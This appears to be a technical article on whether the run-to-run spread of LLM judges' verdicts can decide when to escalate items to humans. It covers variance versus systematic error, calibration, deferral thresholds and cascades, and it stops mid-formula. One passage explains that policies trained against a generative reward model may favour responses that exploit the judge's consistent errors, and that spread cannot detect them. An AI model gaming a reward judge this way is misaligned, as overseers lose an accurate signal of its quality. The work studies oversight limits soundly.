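# Using the Sampling Spread of a Generative Judge to Decide When to Ask a Human

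## What repeated judgments can and cannot show

A generative judge is a language model that reads another model's output, writes an assessment and ends with a verdict, such as a choice between two answers, a yes or no on whether an answer is correct, or a rating from 1 to 10. When human assessment would cost too much or take too long, developers use judges to compare models, check products in use and supply the reward for training new models. A judge that supplies the reward is called a generative reward model. Older reward models output only a number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the generative kind as writing out a critique and a chain of reasoning. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), lists another generative design, which takes the reward from the probabilities the model assigns to words.

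Sampling spread is how much a judge's verdicts or scores vary over repeated runs on the same item with the same prompt. A common proposal is to pass an item to a human, which is called escalation, when the judge keeps changing its verdict. This is practical because measuring spread requires only a few more calls to the model, with no human labels or access to its internals. However, a judge can also give the same wrong verdict every time, and spread can't flag those errors.

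### Where the randomness comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it draws less probable tokens more often. A judge that writes three paragraphs before its score needs hundreds of draws, and a different word early on can change the rest of the assessment.

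Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but usually does not eliminate it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which a chip adds numbers affects the last digits of the total. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which varies with server load, changes that order. A user who sends the same prompt twice can therefore get slightly different probabilities. When the two most probable tokens are nearly tied, the difference is enough to swap them, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this noise on several kinds of chip and found it negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. This slightly helps a system that uses spread to decide when to ask a human,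 because even the accidental variation falls mostly on close calls, though its size differs widely between judges, as *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found.

Users often cannot control the temperature. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) counted 33 models out of 205 without a working temperature control, including OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family and Anthropic's releases from Opus 4.7 on. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it, according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026). Microsoft's documentation lists both temperature and log-probabilities as unsupported with reasoning models. Log-probabilities would otherwise show users how strongly the model favoured its verdict. Repeated runs are one of the few remaining sources of information about judges with these restrictions.

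Where a judge's temperature is adjustable, changing it can change the spread of scores without changing the error much. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), five runs on each of 30 items gave an average standard deviation of 0.07 points at temperature 0 and 1.01 at temperature 1. The judge's mean scores followed the true levels equally well at both settings, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. A standard deviation of one point therefore means little until it is compared with the spread on other items under the same judge, prompt and settings.

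### Measuring the spread

For scores s₁ to sₖ from k runs, with mean s̄, the usual measure is the sample variance:

s² = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (k − 1)

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it is in the same units as the rating scale. Ratings of 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 have a mean of 8, a variance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.7.

For verdicts the simplest measure is vote share, the fraction of runs that give the majority verdict. Many papers call it self-consistency. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, writes it as

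C = n_maj / K

where K is the number of runs and n_maj the number that give the most common verdict. Nine votes out of eleven make 0.82. Vote share has a floor that depends on the number of options: one half for a choice between two answers and, as Ding points out, near one quarter for a choice among four, even if the model answers at random. So a share of 0.55 is close to a coin toss with two options and a clear preference with four.

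The entropy of the verdicts uses the whole split and not only the largest part of it:

H = −Σ pᵥ log₂ pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the fraction of runs that give verdict v. Entropy is 0 when all runs agree and 1 bit when two verdicts split evenly.

When a judge can give only two verdicts, variance, vote share and entropy all rank items in the same order, because each depends only on how far the split is from even. On longer scales, the rankings can differ. For example, five ratings of 7 and five of 8 have the same vote share and entropy as five ratings of 2 and five of 9, but a much lower variance.

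A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of any measure of the judge's spread. If a judge gives the same verdict on an item 90% of the time, five runs will still be unanimous 59% of the time. The variance computed directly from the vote fractions is also too low, by an average of one fifth with five runs.

### Variance and systematic error

None of these formulas contains the right answer. To see what follows from that, call the score on a single run S, its average over endlessly many runs μ, and the human score h. The error of one run is S − h, or (S − μ) + (μ − h). Squaring gives

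(S − h)² = (S − μ)² + 2(S − μ)(μ − h) + (μ − h)²

Now average over runs. The first term becomes the variance of S. The middle term vanishes, because μ − h is a constant and S − μ averages to zero. What remains is

expected squared error = variance + (μ − h)²

The gap μ − h is the systematic error. Repeated runs estimate the judge's variance but not this gap, just as stepping on a bathroom scale ten times shows whether the reading varies but not whether it is three kilos too high. If humans disagree about h, their variance adds a third term, which no improvement to the judge can remove. Engineers who test measuring gauges routinely separate the sources of variation, and *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) applies their approach to judges.

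Suppose two judges rate the same answer on a 10-point scale, and the human score is 5.

| | Mean score | Standard deviation | Variance | Squared systematic error | Expected squared error, one run | Expected squared error, mean of 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady judge | 8 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 9 | 9.36 | 9.03 |
| Wavering judge | 6 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 3.25 | 1.20 |

The steady judge has nearly three times the error of the wavering one. Averaging eleven runs divides the variance by eleven, which greatly reduces the wavering judge's error but barely changes the steady judge's. If the two rows described two items under a single judge, a rule that escalates the item with the larger spread would send the human the wrong item.

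The same arithmetic applies to verdicts. If a wrong verdict counts as 1 and a right one as 0, and p is the chance that a run gives a wrong verdict, then the squared systematic error is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). They sum to p, the error rate. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) derives this decomposition for judges that rank wrong solutions against right ones.

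Suppose a judge votes 11 times on each of two items, and each vote has a 98% chance of being wrong on the first item and a 60% chance of being right on the second. On the first item, all eleven votes are wrong 80% of the time (0.98¹¹), and at least nine are wrong 99.9% of the time. On the second, the majority is right about 75% of the time, but the votes split six to five or seven to four, in either direction, in two thirds of cases. If the system accepts a verdict only when at least nine of the eleven votes agree, it almost always accepts the wrong verdict on the first item, and it sends the second to a human seven times in eight even though the majority verdict there is probably right.

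If a judge errs on an item with probability p, the spread of its verdicts is p(1 − p), which is symmetric around one half. So an item on which the judge errs 98% of the time has the same spread as one on which it errs 2% of the time, and no number of further votes can separate them. Between p = 0 and one half, the true spread rises with p and ranks items perfectly by error rate. Above one half, spread falls as the error rate rises. For verdicts, the usefulness of spread as an alarm therefore depends on how many of the judge's errors fall on items it gets wrong more than half the time.

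For scores, the condition is looser. Items with a large spread tend to have a large expected error on a single run, because the spread is part of that error, unless systematic error shrinks as spread grows. But many systems already average several runs. Averaging k runs leaves only 1/k of the variance, so most of the remaining error may be systematic. Spread can help identify that error only if the judge's scores also vary more on items where their average is wrong. This is plausible for some tasks, since a hard item might increase both spread and systematic error, but the algebra doesn't guarantee it.

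Buvanesh and colleagues measured the variance and the squared systematic error for models that scored their own solutions to maths, coding and puzzle problems in random groups of four. Between 10 and 20 rounds of scoring, the variance fell by 19 to 28%, while the squared systematic error changed by at most 8%. The squared systematic error made up 66 to 87% of the ranking error at 20 rounds, and they estimate that it would reach 91 to 99% with unlimited rounds. Those figures come from two fairly small open models, but the systematic part also levelled off with Gemini 3.1 Pro on terminal tasks. Extra rounds helped early on because averaging makes a judge more likely to pick the solution it already favours, which is also why eleven votes raise accuracy from 60% to 75%. On some pairs the judge favours the wrong solution, so averaging makes the error more certain.

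A judge can repeat an error with almost no spread in its ratings, as a case from the same study shows. The problem is to find the smallest possible product of three positive numbers, and the answer is 1/576. One wrong solution assumed, with no basis in the problem, that all three numbers were greater than 1, and arrived at 576. When GPT-OSS-20B rated this solution alone 20 times, it gave 10 out of 10 on 19 runs, for a mean of 9.95. When it rated the same solution in random groups of four, it gave a 1 or a 2 on 17 of 20 runs. In one of those runs, its written reasoning started from the conflict between 576 and 1/576 and then identified the faulty assumption. Systematic error thus depends on the prompt as well as the judge, and changing the prompt may remove an error that persists when the same prompt is repeated.

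Comparisons between judges also suggest that much of the error is systematic. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared ten runs of a single judge with the scores of three different judges. Depending on the metric, the standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054 within a judge and 0.100 to 0.221 between judges. Judges that consistently disagree about the same output cannot all be right, so at least some have a systematic error that re-running any one of them would not reveal. On a well-known set of chat questions, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in benchmark results to fixed offsets between judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) identifies one source of such error, a preference for whichever answer comes first, which can skew the majority verdict however many trials one averages. Agreement between judges does not prove them correct either, because,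 as Ba and colleagues warn, models with overlapping training data may agree for the same wrong reason.

The balance between bias and variance varies with the task. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) applied the same split to models that answered exam questions and fixed software, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. If this holds for judges, spread should detect a larger share of errors on tasks that need long assessments than on those that need quick verdicts. But the paper tested models doing tasks rather than grading them, so the result is little more than a reason to expect differences between tasks.

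### What each use needs from the signal

Developers could use a judge's sampling spread to decide when to defer to a human, which items experts should label, and when to hold back updates in training. Alternative signals are disagreement among several different judges, verbalized confidence (a number the judge states when asked how sure it is), and token probability (the probability the model assigns to the verdict word, read from its output without repeated sampling). Conformal methods can be applied to any of these signals, using human-labelled items to get an error or coverage guarantee.

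Deferral means accepting the judge's verdict on some items and escalating the rest. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, write this as a rule that accepts the verdict if the confidence is at least λ and otherwise abstains. Vote share can serve as the confidence. The rule needs a ranking of items with the wrong verdicts at the bottom. Coverage is the fraction of items on which the system accepts the verdict, so a system that accepts 800 verdicts out of 1,000 has a coverage of 0.8. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted items. Plotting selective risk against coverage as λ varies gives what *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) and others call the risk-coverage curve.

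*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) has a clear example of such a curve, though it ranks a model's answers by the model's confidence in them, not by a judge's sampling spread. The error rate was 7.31% over all 1,218 test prompts, 2.56% among the most confident 80% of answers, and zero among the most confident 35%. The least confident 20%, or 243 answers, contained about 64 of the 89 errors, so a reviewer who read only those would have found a mistake in roughly one of every four.

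AUROC measures the quality of a ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties get half credit, as in the formula in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026). Ties are common with vote shares because eleven votes on a two-way choice allow only six different values. For example, if three correct verdicts have vote shares of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.9 and 0.7, the correct verdict has the higher share in three of the six possible pairs and ties in one. The AUROC is 3.5/6, or about 0.58, while a random ranking would get 0.5 on average.

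Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a judge's confidence and how often it is right. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) computes it by sorting items by confidence into ten bins of equal width, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps weighted by bin size. If a bin holds 100 verdicts with an average vote share of 0.95, and 70 of them are right, its gap is 0.25. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) argues that good calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for deferral. A judge with a confidence of 0.7 on every item and an accuracy of 70% has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is useless for choosing which items to escalate.

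Someone still has to set the threshold, and can do so with a calibration set, which is a batch of human-labelled items. With 500 of them, one can look for the lowest vote share at which the accepted verdicts disagree with the humans no more than 10% of the time. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses labelled items in this way for a judge that flags its uncertain cases for human review. Jung and colleagues showed that the threshold can carry a guarantee if it is chosen with a suitable statistical test. The guarantee requires new items to resemble the calibration items. The usual formal condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new items together is equally probable. A threshold set on customer-service chats has no guarantee on legal contracts, or on the same kind of chats after the company replaces the chatbot that writes the replies.

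Choosing which items experts should label calls for a forecast of what a label would change. Two kinds of uncertainty matter here. Aleatoric uncertainty is real disagreement among humans: if half of a panel finds a joke offensive and half does not, more panellists will not make it unanimous. Epistemic uncertainty is the judge's own ignorance. A judge without access to a shop's refund policy cannot check whether a reply states it correctly, and one label from an expert may settle the matter. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, shows that the entropy of the predicted label is exactly the sum of the two:

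total uncertainty = expected disagreement among experts + expected information from one more label

Ranking items by the total can therefore send experts to disputes that their labels will not reduce. Sampling spread differs from both parts of that total. A judge's answers may vary because people would disagree, because the judge lacks a fact, or just because of a high temperature setting. A judge that lacks a fact may also make the same guess every time, so the spread would be close to zero even though a label would be valuable.

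In reinforcement learning, a generative reward model scores rollouts, which are responses sampled from the model during training, and the procedure then makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Holding back the update where the judge's scores disagree would protect training if disagreement were a sign of exploited reward, meaning responses that score well because of a flaw in the judge. Spread can reveal a bad rollout that got a high score by luck on a single run, since further runs would tend to score it lower, but it can't reveal an error that the judge makes every time. Training favours responses that get reward reliably, so the ones that exploit the judge may well be those with the least spread. The solution with nineteen perfect tens, for example, would have received close to full reward whenever it came up. Calibration sets are also less reliable in training, because as the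 model learns, its responses drift away from the ones that humans labelled at the start.

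## How much a judge changes its verdict when asked again

Sampling spread can help choose which items to send to a human only if it varies between items. Experiments that repeat the same judgments suggest that it usually does. Most verdict changes occur on a minority of items, but the size of that minority depends heavily on the judge, and a handful of runs is often too few to identify those items.

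### Repeated runs with normal sampling

*The Coin Flip Judge?* has the most runs per item. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the same two answers 50 times on each of 29 questions, at temperature 1. They also rated each answer 50 times on a 10-point scale. On average, 13.6% of the votes on a question went against the majority, but the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. GPT-4o-mini was unanimous on 8 questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 10, but each judge also had 8 questions on which more than a fifth of the votes went against the majority. On one reasoning question, GPT-4.1-mini's most common verdict got 44% of the votes, which is possible because the judge could also call a tie.

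The design probably makes these figures higher than they would be in ordinary use. The answers in each pair were of similar quality, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4, and pairs with a clear winner should produce fewer changes. The order of the two answers also varied at random between trials, so some of the changes may come from the order rather than from sampling.

The two judges were inconsistent on different kinds of question. On knowledge and role-play, under 5% of each judge's votes fell outside the majority. On ethics the figure was 0% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for GPT-4.1-mini, and on reasoning it was 11% and 32%. Each category had only two to four questions, so these results are weak evidence about ethics or reasoning in general. They suggest, though, that a list of difficult questions compiled using one judge may not suit another.

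For the ratings, the study reports an intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items rather than between runs. It was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. Across both judges, 44.7% of the variance was within questions. That share is high partly because nearly all the answers chosen scored around 9, so scores varied little between questions. The standard deviation within a question was about 0.6 points, or a variance of 0.36. If the items' average scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same variance within questions would make up only 8% of the total.

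*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) used far more items but only three runs of each. It measured the self-agreement of three open models, with sampling switched on, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when runs agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The correction for chance matters when one verdict is common. If a judge calls 95% of summaries accurate, two runs that assigned verdicts at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time.

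When the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article, alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. When they chose between two chatbot conversations, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversations. For Qwen3-32B and a DeepSeek model, agreement between runs was high when they rated summaries for coherence or factual consistency, but low when they rated the same summaries for fluency.

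### Repeated runs at temperature zero

*Pinned and Still Unstable* ran four judges at temperature 0, ten times per item. On two of its benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), the judge compares a model's answer with a fixed reference answer. The study counts the pairs of runs that disagree, whereas *The Coin Flip Judge?* counts votes outside the majority, so their percentages are not comparable. If an item's ten runs split 8–2, 20% of the votes are outside the majority, but 16 of the 45 pairs of runs (36%) disagree.

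| Judge | Disagreeing pairs of runs, Arena-Hard | Disagreeing pairs of runs, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. Of the other 12.5%, only about a quarter split 9–1, and half split 7–3 or closer. When the other judges gave mixed verdicts, the splits were about as even, so the judges differ mainly in how many comparisons they judge inconsistently.

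Escalating every comparison with at least one changed verdict would send humans about one in eight of Gemini's comparisons and one in 260 of Haiku's. Haiku's low rate would be good if its verdicts were nearly always right, but the experiment had no human verdicts to check them against. Some of the difference between the two judges may come from the set-up. The cloud service may have returned stored answers to repeated requests, which would make a judge look steadier than it is, and Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget available.

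Some evidence suggests that spread grows when a judge lacks information. On a third benchmark, MT-Bench, the judges rated answers to follow-up questions without seeing the first part of the conversation. For example, they saw a request to revise an earlier answer but not the earlier answer itself. The standard deviation of Gemini's ratings averaged 0.21 points on these items and 0.11 on opening questions, and the other judges had a similar gap. This difference would help a rule that uses spread to decide when to ask a human, but Gemini still gave the same rating in all ten runs on 82% of the follow-up items.

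Judges that write no assessment can also change their verdicts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. In five passes over graded chemistry answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, presumably on close calls. Perplexity's Decider, which also returns only probabilities, gave identical results in two runs a few minutes apart. GPT-5.6 Luna, which writes an explanation and runs only at temperature 1, gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 items in a spot check.

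### Why averages stay stable

Benchmark averages change little under the same conditions. For *MÖVE*, GPT-4o mini scored 200 items per task ten times at temperature 0, and the 95% confidence intervals for its mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini put the same five models in its top five in all ten runs.

Verdict changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose 5% of verdicts, or 25, differ between two runs of a 500-prompt benchmark. If each change is equally likely to help or hurt the model under test, the net change is typically about five verdicts (the square root of 25), or one percentage point. Models several points apart therefore keep their order, but two Llama models with win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval 2 swapped places in four of Gemini's ten runs.

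Every changed verdict affects a system that acts on individual items. It would accept each of the 25 answers whose verdict changed on one run and reject it on another. A benchmark's average can stay stable because opposite changes cancel out, so its stability is no evidence that the judge can be trusted with single decisions.

### What temperature and wording change

Temperature mostly changes how often a judge departs from the verdict it favours. Suppose a judge gives its verdict without writing an assessment first, and at temperature 1 it picks answer A in 80% of runs, which is odds of 4 to 1. A temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T, so they become 16 to 1 (94% of runs) at temperature 0.5 and 2 to 1 (67%) at temperature 2. The judge still favours A at each temperature, so with enough runs the majority verdict stays the same, whether or not it is right. Lowering the temperature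 makes individual runs more accurate on items where the favoured verdict is right and less accurate where it is wrong, and these effects partly cancel over many items. The calculation is only approximate for judges that write an assessment first, because temperature also affects what they write.

The measurements roughly fit this picture. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the votes outside the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Even at temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini's votes split evenly on one question. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) instead measured accuracy by comparing judges' scores with a program's reference scores for plans in which an AI agent lists the software tools it will use. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, average agreement with the program changed by at most 0.6 percentage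 points for one judge and 0.25 for another. These averages don't show how many individual scores changed.

Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the options directly on the summary-checking task. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Judge | Single sampled run (average) | Sampling switched off | Majority of three sampled runs |
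|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

The paper concludes that switching sampling off hurts performance, but the evidence is thin, since none of the losses is larger than the standard deviation between single runs. The gain from voting is clearer, at 1.2 to 2.5 points. So a developer who turns sampling off to get consistent verdicts loses the spread as a signal and probably gains no accuracy.

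Prompt wording is different because it can change the favoured verdict. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tried a second prompt with the same meaning on ten questions. The share of votes outside the majority moved by an average of 13.4 percentage points per question, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The questions had no reference answers, so it is unclear which prompt was better. Verma and colleagues measured agreement with a reference. For one judge shown the correct tool calls, a prompt that asked for a separate score on each criterion raised agreement by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. For a second judge the gain was smaller, and on hard items agreement fell by 0.8 points.

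A vote-share threshold therefore applies only to the prompt and temperature for which the developer set it. In the example above, a rule that sends items with a share below 0.9 to a human would usually send this item at temperature 1 but usually not at 0.5, even though the judge favours the same answer at both temperatures.

### How many runs are enough

*The Coin Flip Judge?* also estimated how many votes it takes to reproduce the majority verdict of all 50 trials. One vote matched it 86.6% of the time, about three votes reached 90%, and eleven reached 95%. These figures are averages over easy and hard questions. For the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and 50 were not enough for 95%. All these percentages measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong.

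To decide whether to escalate to a human, the system needs to know whether the judge is divided, but not which answer would win. The table covers both questions for a choice between two answers, assuming independent runs. The true vote share is the share an answer would get over infinitely many runs.

| True vote share | 5 runs all agree | 11 runs all agree | Runs needed for the majority to match the favoured verdict 95% of the time |
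|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 7% | under 1% | about 270 |
| 0.6 | 9% | under 1% | about 65 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 2% | 15 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 9% | 7 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 31% | 3 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 1 |

With five votes, the majority share can only be 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0. An item with a true share of 0.8 gets a unanimous vote about a third of the time, so five votes separate steady items from divided ones rather poorly.

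Suppose that 900 of 1,000 items are steady, with a true share of 0.99, and the other 100 are divided, with a true share of 0.8. With five votes per item, a rule that escalates any item without a unanimous verdict would catch 67 divided items and 44 steady ones. With eleven votes, a rule that tolerates one dissent would catch 68 divided items and only 5 steady ones. The human would then read about 40 fewer steady items, while the number of divided items caught would barely change.

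Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of a verdict. *Pinned and Still Unstable* cost roughly $5,000 for about 505,000 verdicts, or one cent each. Based on the totals that Rao and Callison-Burch report, a verdict on a single criterion costs about 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.4 cents with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Eleven runs therefore cost between 0.4 and 11 cents per item. A service that checks 100,000 items a day would spend between $400 and $11,000 a day, and the upper end of that range is a reason to use fewer runs.

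A system can use fewer runs by starting with a few and continuing only where they disagree. *The Coin Flip Judge?* recommends 5 to 10 trials first and 20 to 50 for borderline cases. A shorter first round reduces the number of runs further but misses more divided items. If the system stops when the first three runs agree and otherwise continues to eleven, an item with a true share of 0.99 needs only 3.2 runs on average. But three runs also agree 52% of the time on items with a true share of 0.8, so the system would accept about half of these divided items without further runs.

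## Agreement and correctness in 265,000 sampled answers

Most experiments that re-run judges have no correct verdicts for comparison, so they measure how often a judge changes its verdict but not how often it is wrong. Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (July 2026) compares vote share with correctness on exam questions that have an answer key, but its models answered questions rather than judging anyone's output.

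Some of the result should still apply to judges, because a verdict is also an answer chosen from a short list, and in both cases vote share measures how strongly the model favours one option. The percentages are less likely to carry over, because many judges choose between two options rather than four, checking a solution can be easier than producing one, and people may disagree about the right verdict, which they seldom do about the answer to a physics question.

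### The models and the questions

Ding's data come from 53 participants in a graduate course, whom the paper calls runners. Each runner asked OpenAI's models an assigned set of questions and sampled 50 answers to each. The sets overlapped, so several runners covered the same question. The 265,000 answers amount to 100 groups of 50 per runner. Runners wrote their own prompts, but each vote share comes from one runner's 50 answers to one question, so it measures sampling spread.

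The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. The models were GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, all since superseded by newer models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, nano was due to shut down on 23 October 2026, and the other two are due to shut down on 14 January 2027. The best score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard is now 95%, and Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark.

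The three models also did much worse in Ding's runs than they can. The table compares their GPQA accuracy in one part of the audit with results from Vals AI and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*.

| Model | Majority answer right, Ding | Vals AI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 30% | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40% | 68% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 33% | 65% | 66% |

Different prompts probably explain much of the gap. Vals AI tells the model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought), while many of Ding's runs asked for the answer straight away. Ding also counts an answer as wrong if the software cannot read it. A generative judge normally writes an assessment before its verdict, so the chain-of-thought runs are the closer comparison.

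### How often the steadiest answers were wrong

Ding's main measure is the rank correlation between an item's vote share and whether its majority answer is right. The correlation is zero if majority answers with a high vote share are right no more often than the rest. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, and all twelve correlations stayed positive when Ding resampled the questions.

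These correlations are easier to compare with other studies as AUROCs. If half of the answers are right and few vote shares are tied, a rank correlation of 0.20 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62, and 0.59 to about 0.84. Ties make the AUROC lower. So vote share ranged from slightly better than chance to fairly good at predicting correctness.

The full GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the three models. Its vote share was at least 0.8 on 77% of GPQA entries (an entry is one runner's 50 answers to one question). A rule that accepted those entries and escalated the rest would be wrong on 48% of the entries it accepted. For GPT-4.1 mini with chain-of-thought, 28% of the answers above the same threshold were wrong, which is much better but still too many to accept without a human check.

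Raising the threshold does little once most items are near the top of the scale. Suppose a model's samples are unanimous on 77 of 100 questions, with 40 of those answers right and 37 wrong. All 77 have a vote share of 1, so no threshold can separate right from wrong among them, and the error rate among accepted answers cannot fall below 48%. Even if the other 23 answers were all wrong, the AUROC would be only 0.69, because 1,480 of the 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer would be ties. GPT-4.1's high vote shares were not all exactly 1, so they were slightly more informative than those in this example. Drawing more samples would help only slightly, by distinguishing a true share of 0.97 from one of 0.99.

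More capable models give unanimous answers more often, and fewer of those answers are wrong. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 77 questions from the American law-school admission test five times each. It got 75 right and was unanimous on 75, but both of its wrong answers were unanimous. A rule that escalated the two questions with split votes would therefore have sent a human two correct answers and missed both errors. On a set of 1,037 questions, the leading models were unanimous on 89 to 95% and small models on only 35 to 45%.

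Many of GPT-4.1's confident errors also recurred from one runner to the next. It gave a confident wrong answer to 28% of the distinct GPQA questions for every runner who tried them, and to 50% for at least one runner. Since different people using different prompts got the same mistake, bad luck in sampling is an unlikely cause. Ding notes that a minority of the questions look ambiguous or have a faulty answer key, so the true rate of confident error is somewhat lower. On AIME, runners less often agreed on a single wrong answer.

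### Votes for a letter

On a multiple-choice test, a high vote share can mean that the model prefers a position in the list. To check this, Ding took 48 GPQA questions, twelve with the right answer at each letter, and drew 50 samples with the options in their original order and 50 in each of two random orders. A model that favours an answer for its content should pick the same answer in every order, even when its letter changes.

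GPT-4.1 mini settled on the same content in all three orders for only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 for 56%. When the options were shuffled, mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. The intervals are wide because there were so few questions, and they overlap (35 to 65% and 19 to 41% for mini). Both models also chose the last option, D, less often than an unbiased model would, whatever it contained (about 15% of the time instead of 25%).

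A vote share of 0.95 for option B may thus partly reflect a preference for the second position, just as some judges prefer whichever answer comes first. Varying the order between runs and counting votes by the answer's content rather than its letter would reveal disagreement behind some of these false agreements.

### The same check on three Claude models

Ding repeated the GPQA measurement on three of Anthropic's models, with the same 48 questions but only ten samples each and no control over the temperature.

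| Model | Rank correlation (95% interval) | Wrong among answers with a vote share of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.29 (0.00 to 0.57) | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 (0.54 to 0.90) | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.44 (0.19 to 0.67) | 36% |

The largest model, Opus, was again the most consistent, with a vote share of at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions, but its majority answer was right on 58%, against 63% for Sonnet. Ding reads this as the same overconfidence as in GPT-4.1. The evidence for a difference between the two Claude models is weak, since the five-point gap in accuracy is about two questions and the intervals for their correlations overlap. Opus 4.7 also scores 90% on the full benchmark in Vals AI's tests, so this check is probably weak evidence of how it behaves when it has room to reason. Sonnet's correlation of 0.74 is the highest in the audit, so vote share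 can work well on these questions with some models.

Ding also used the check to compare errors between the two companies' models. GPT-4.1 and Haiku were both wrong on 15 of 46 shared questions, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option. Given how often each model picks each letter, chance would produce a match 31% of the time. GPT-4.1 matched Sonnet on 10 of 14 shared errors, against 38% expected by chance, and Opus on 6 of 12, against 27%, though the Opus result could still be chance (p = 0.07). Both companies' models tended to have high vote shares on these errors. All four models missed the same six questions, because of either a common misconception or a bad answer key.

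### Escalating to a larger model

A cheaper alternative to asking a human is a cascade, in which a small model answers first and a larger one takes over when the vote share is low. Ding simulated this on GPQA with the three GPT-4.1 models. At its best setting, the cascade got 36% of the questions right, compared with 34% with random escalation. GPT-4.1 mini alone got 40%, and a perfect router would have got 44%.

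Vote share did find somewhat harder questions, but the cascade passed them to GPT-4.1, which was no better at them. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, has a formula that separates these two effects. Let e be the share of escalated answers that are wrong, r the chance that the replacement corrects a wrong answer, and h the chance that it spoils a right one. The average gain per escalated item is

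er − (1 − e)h

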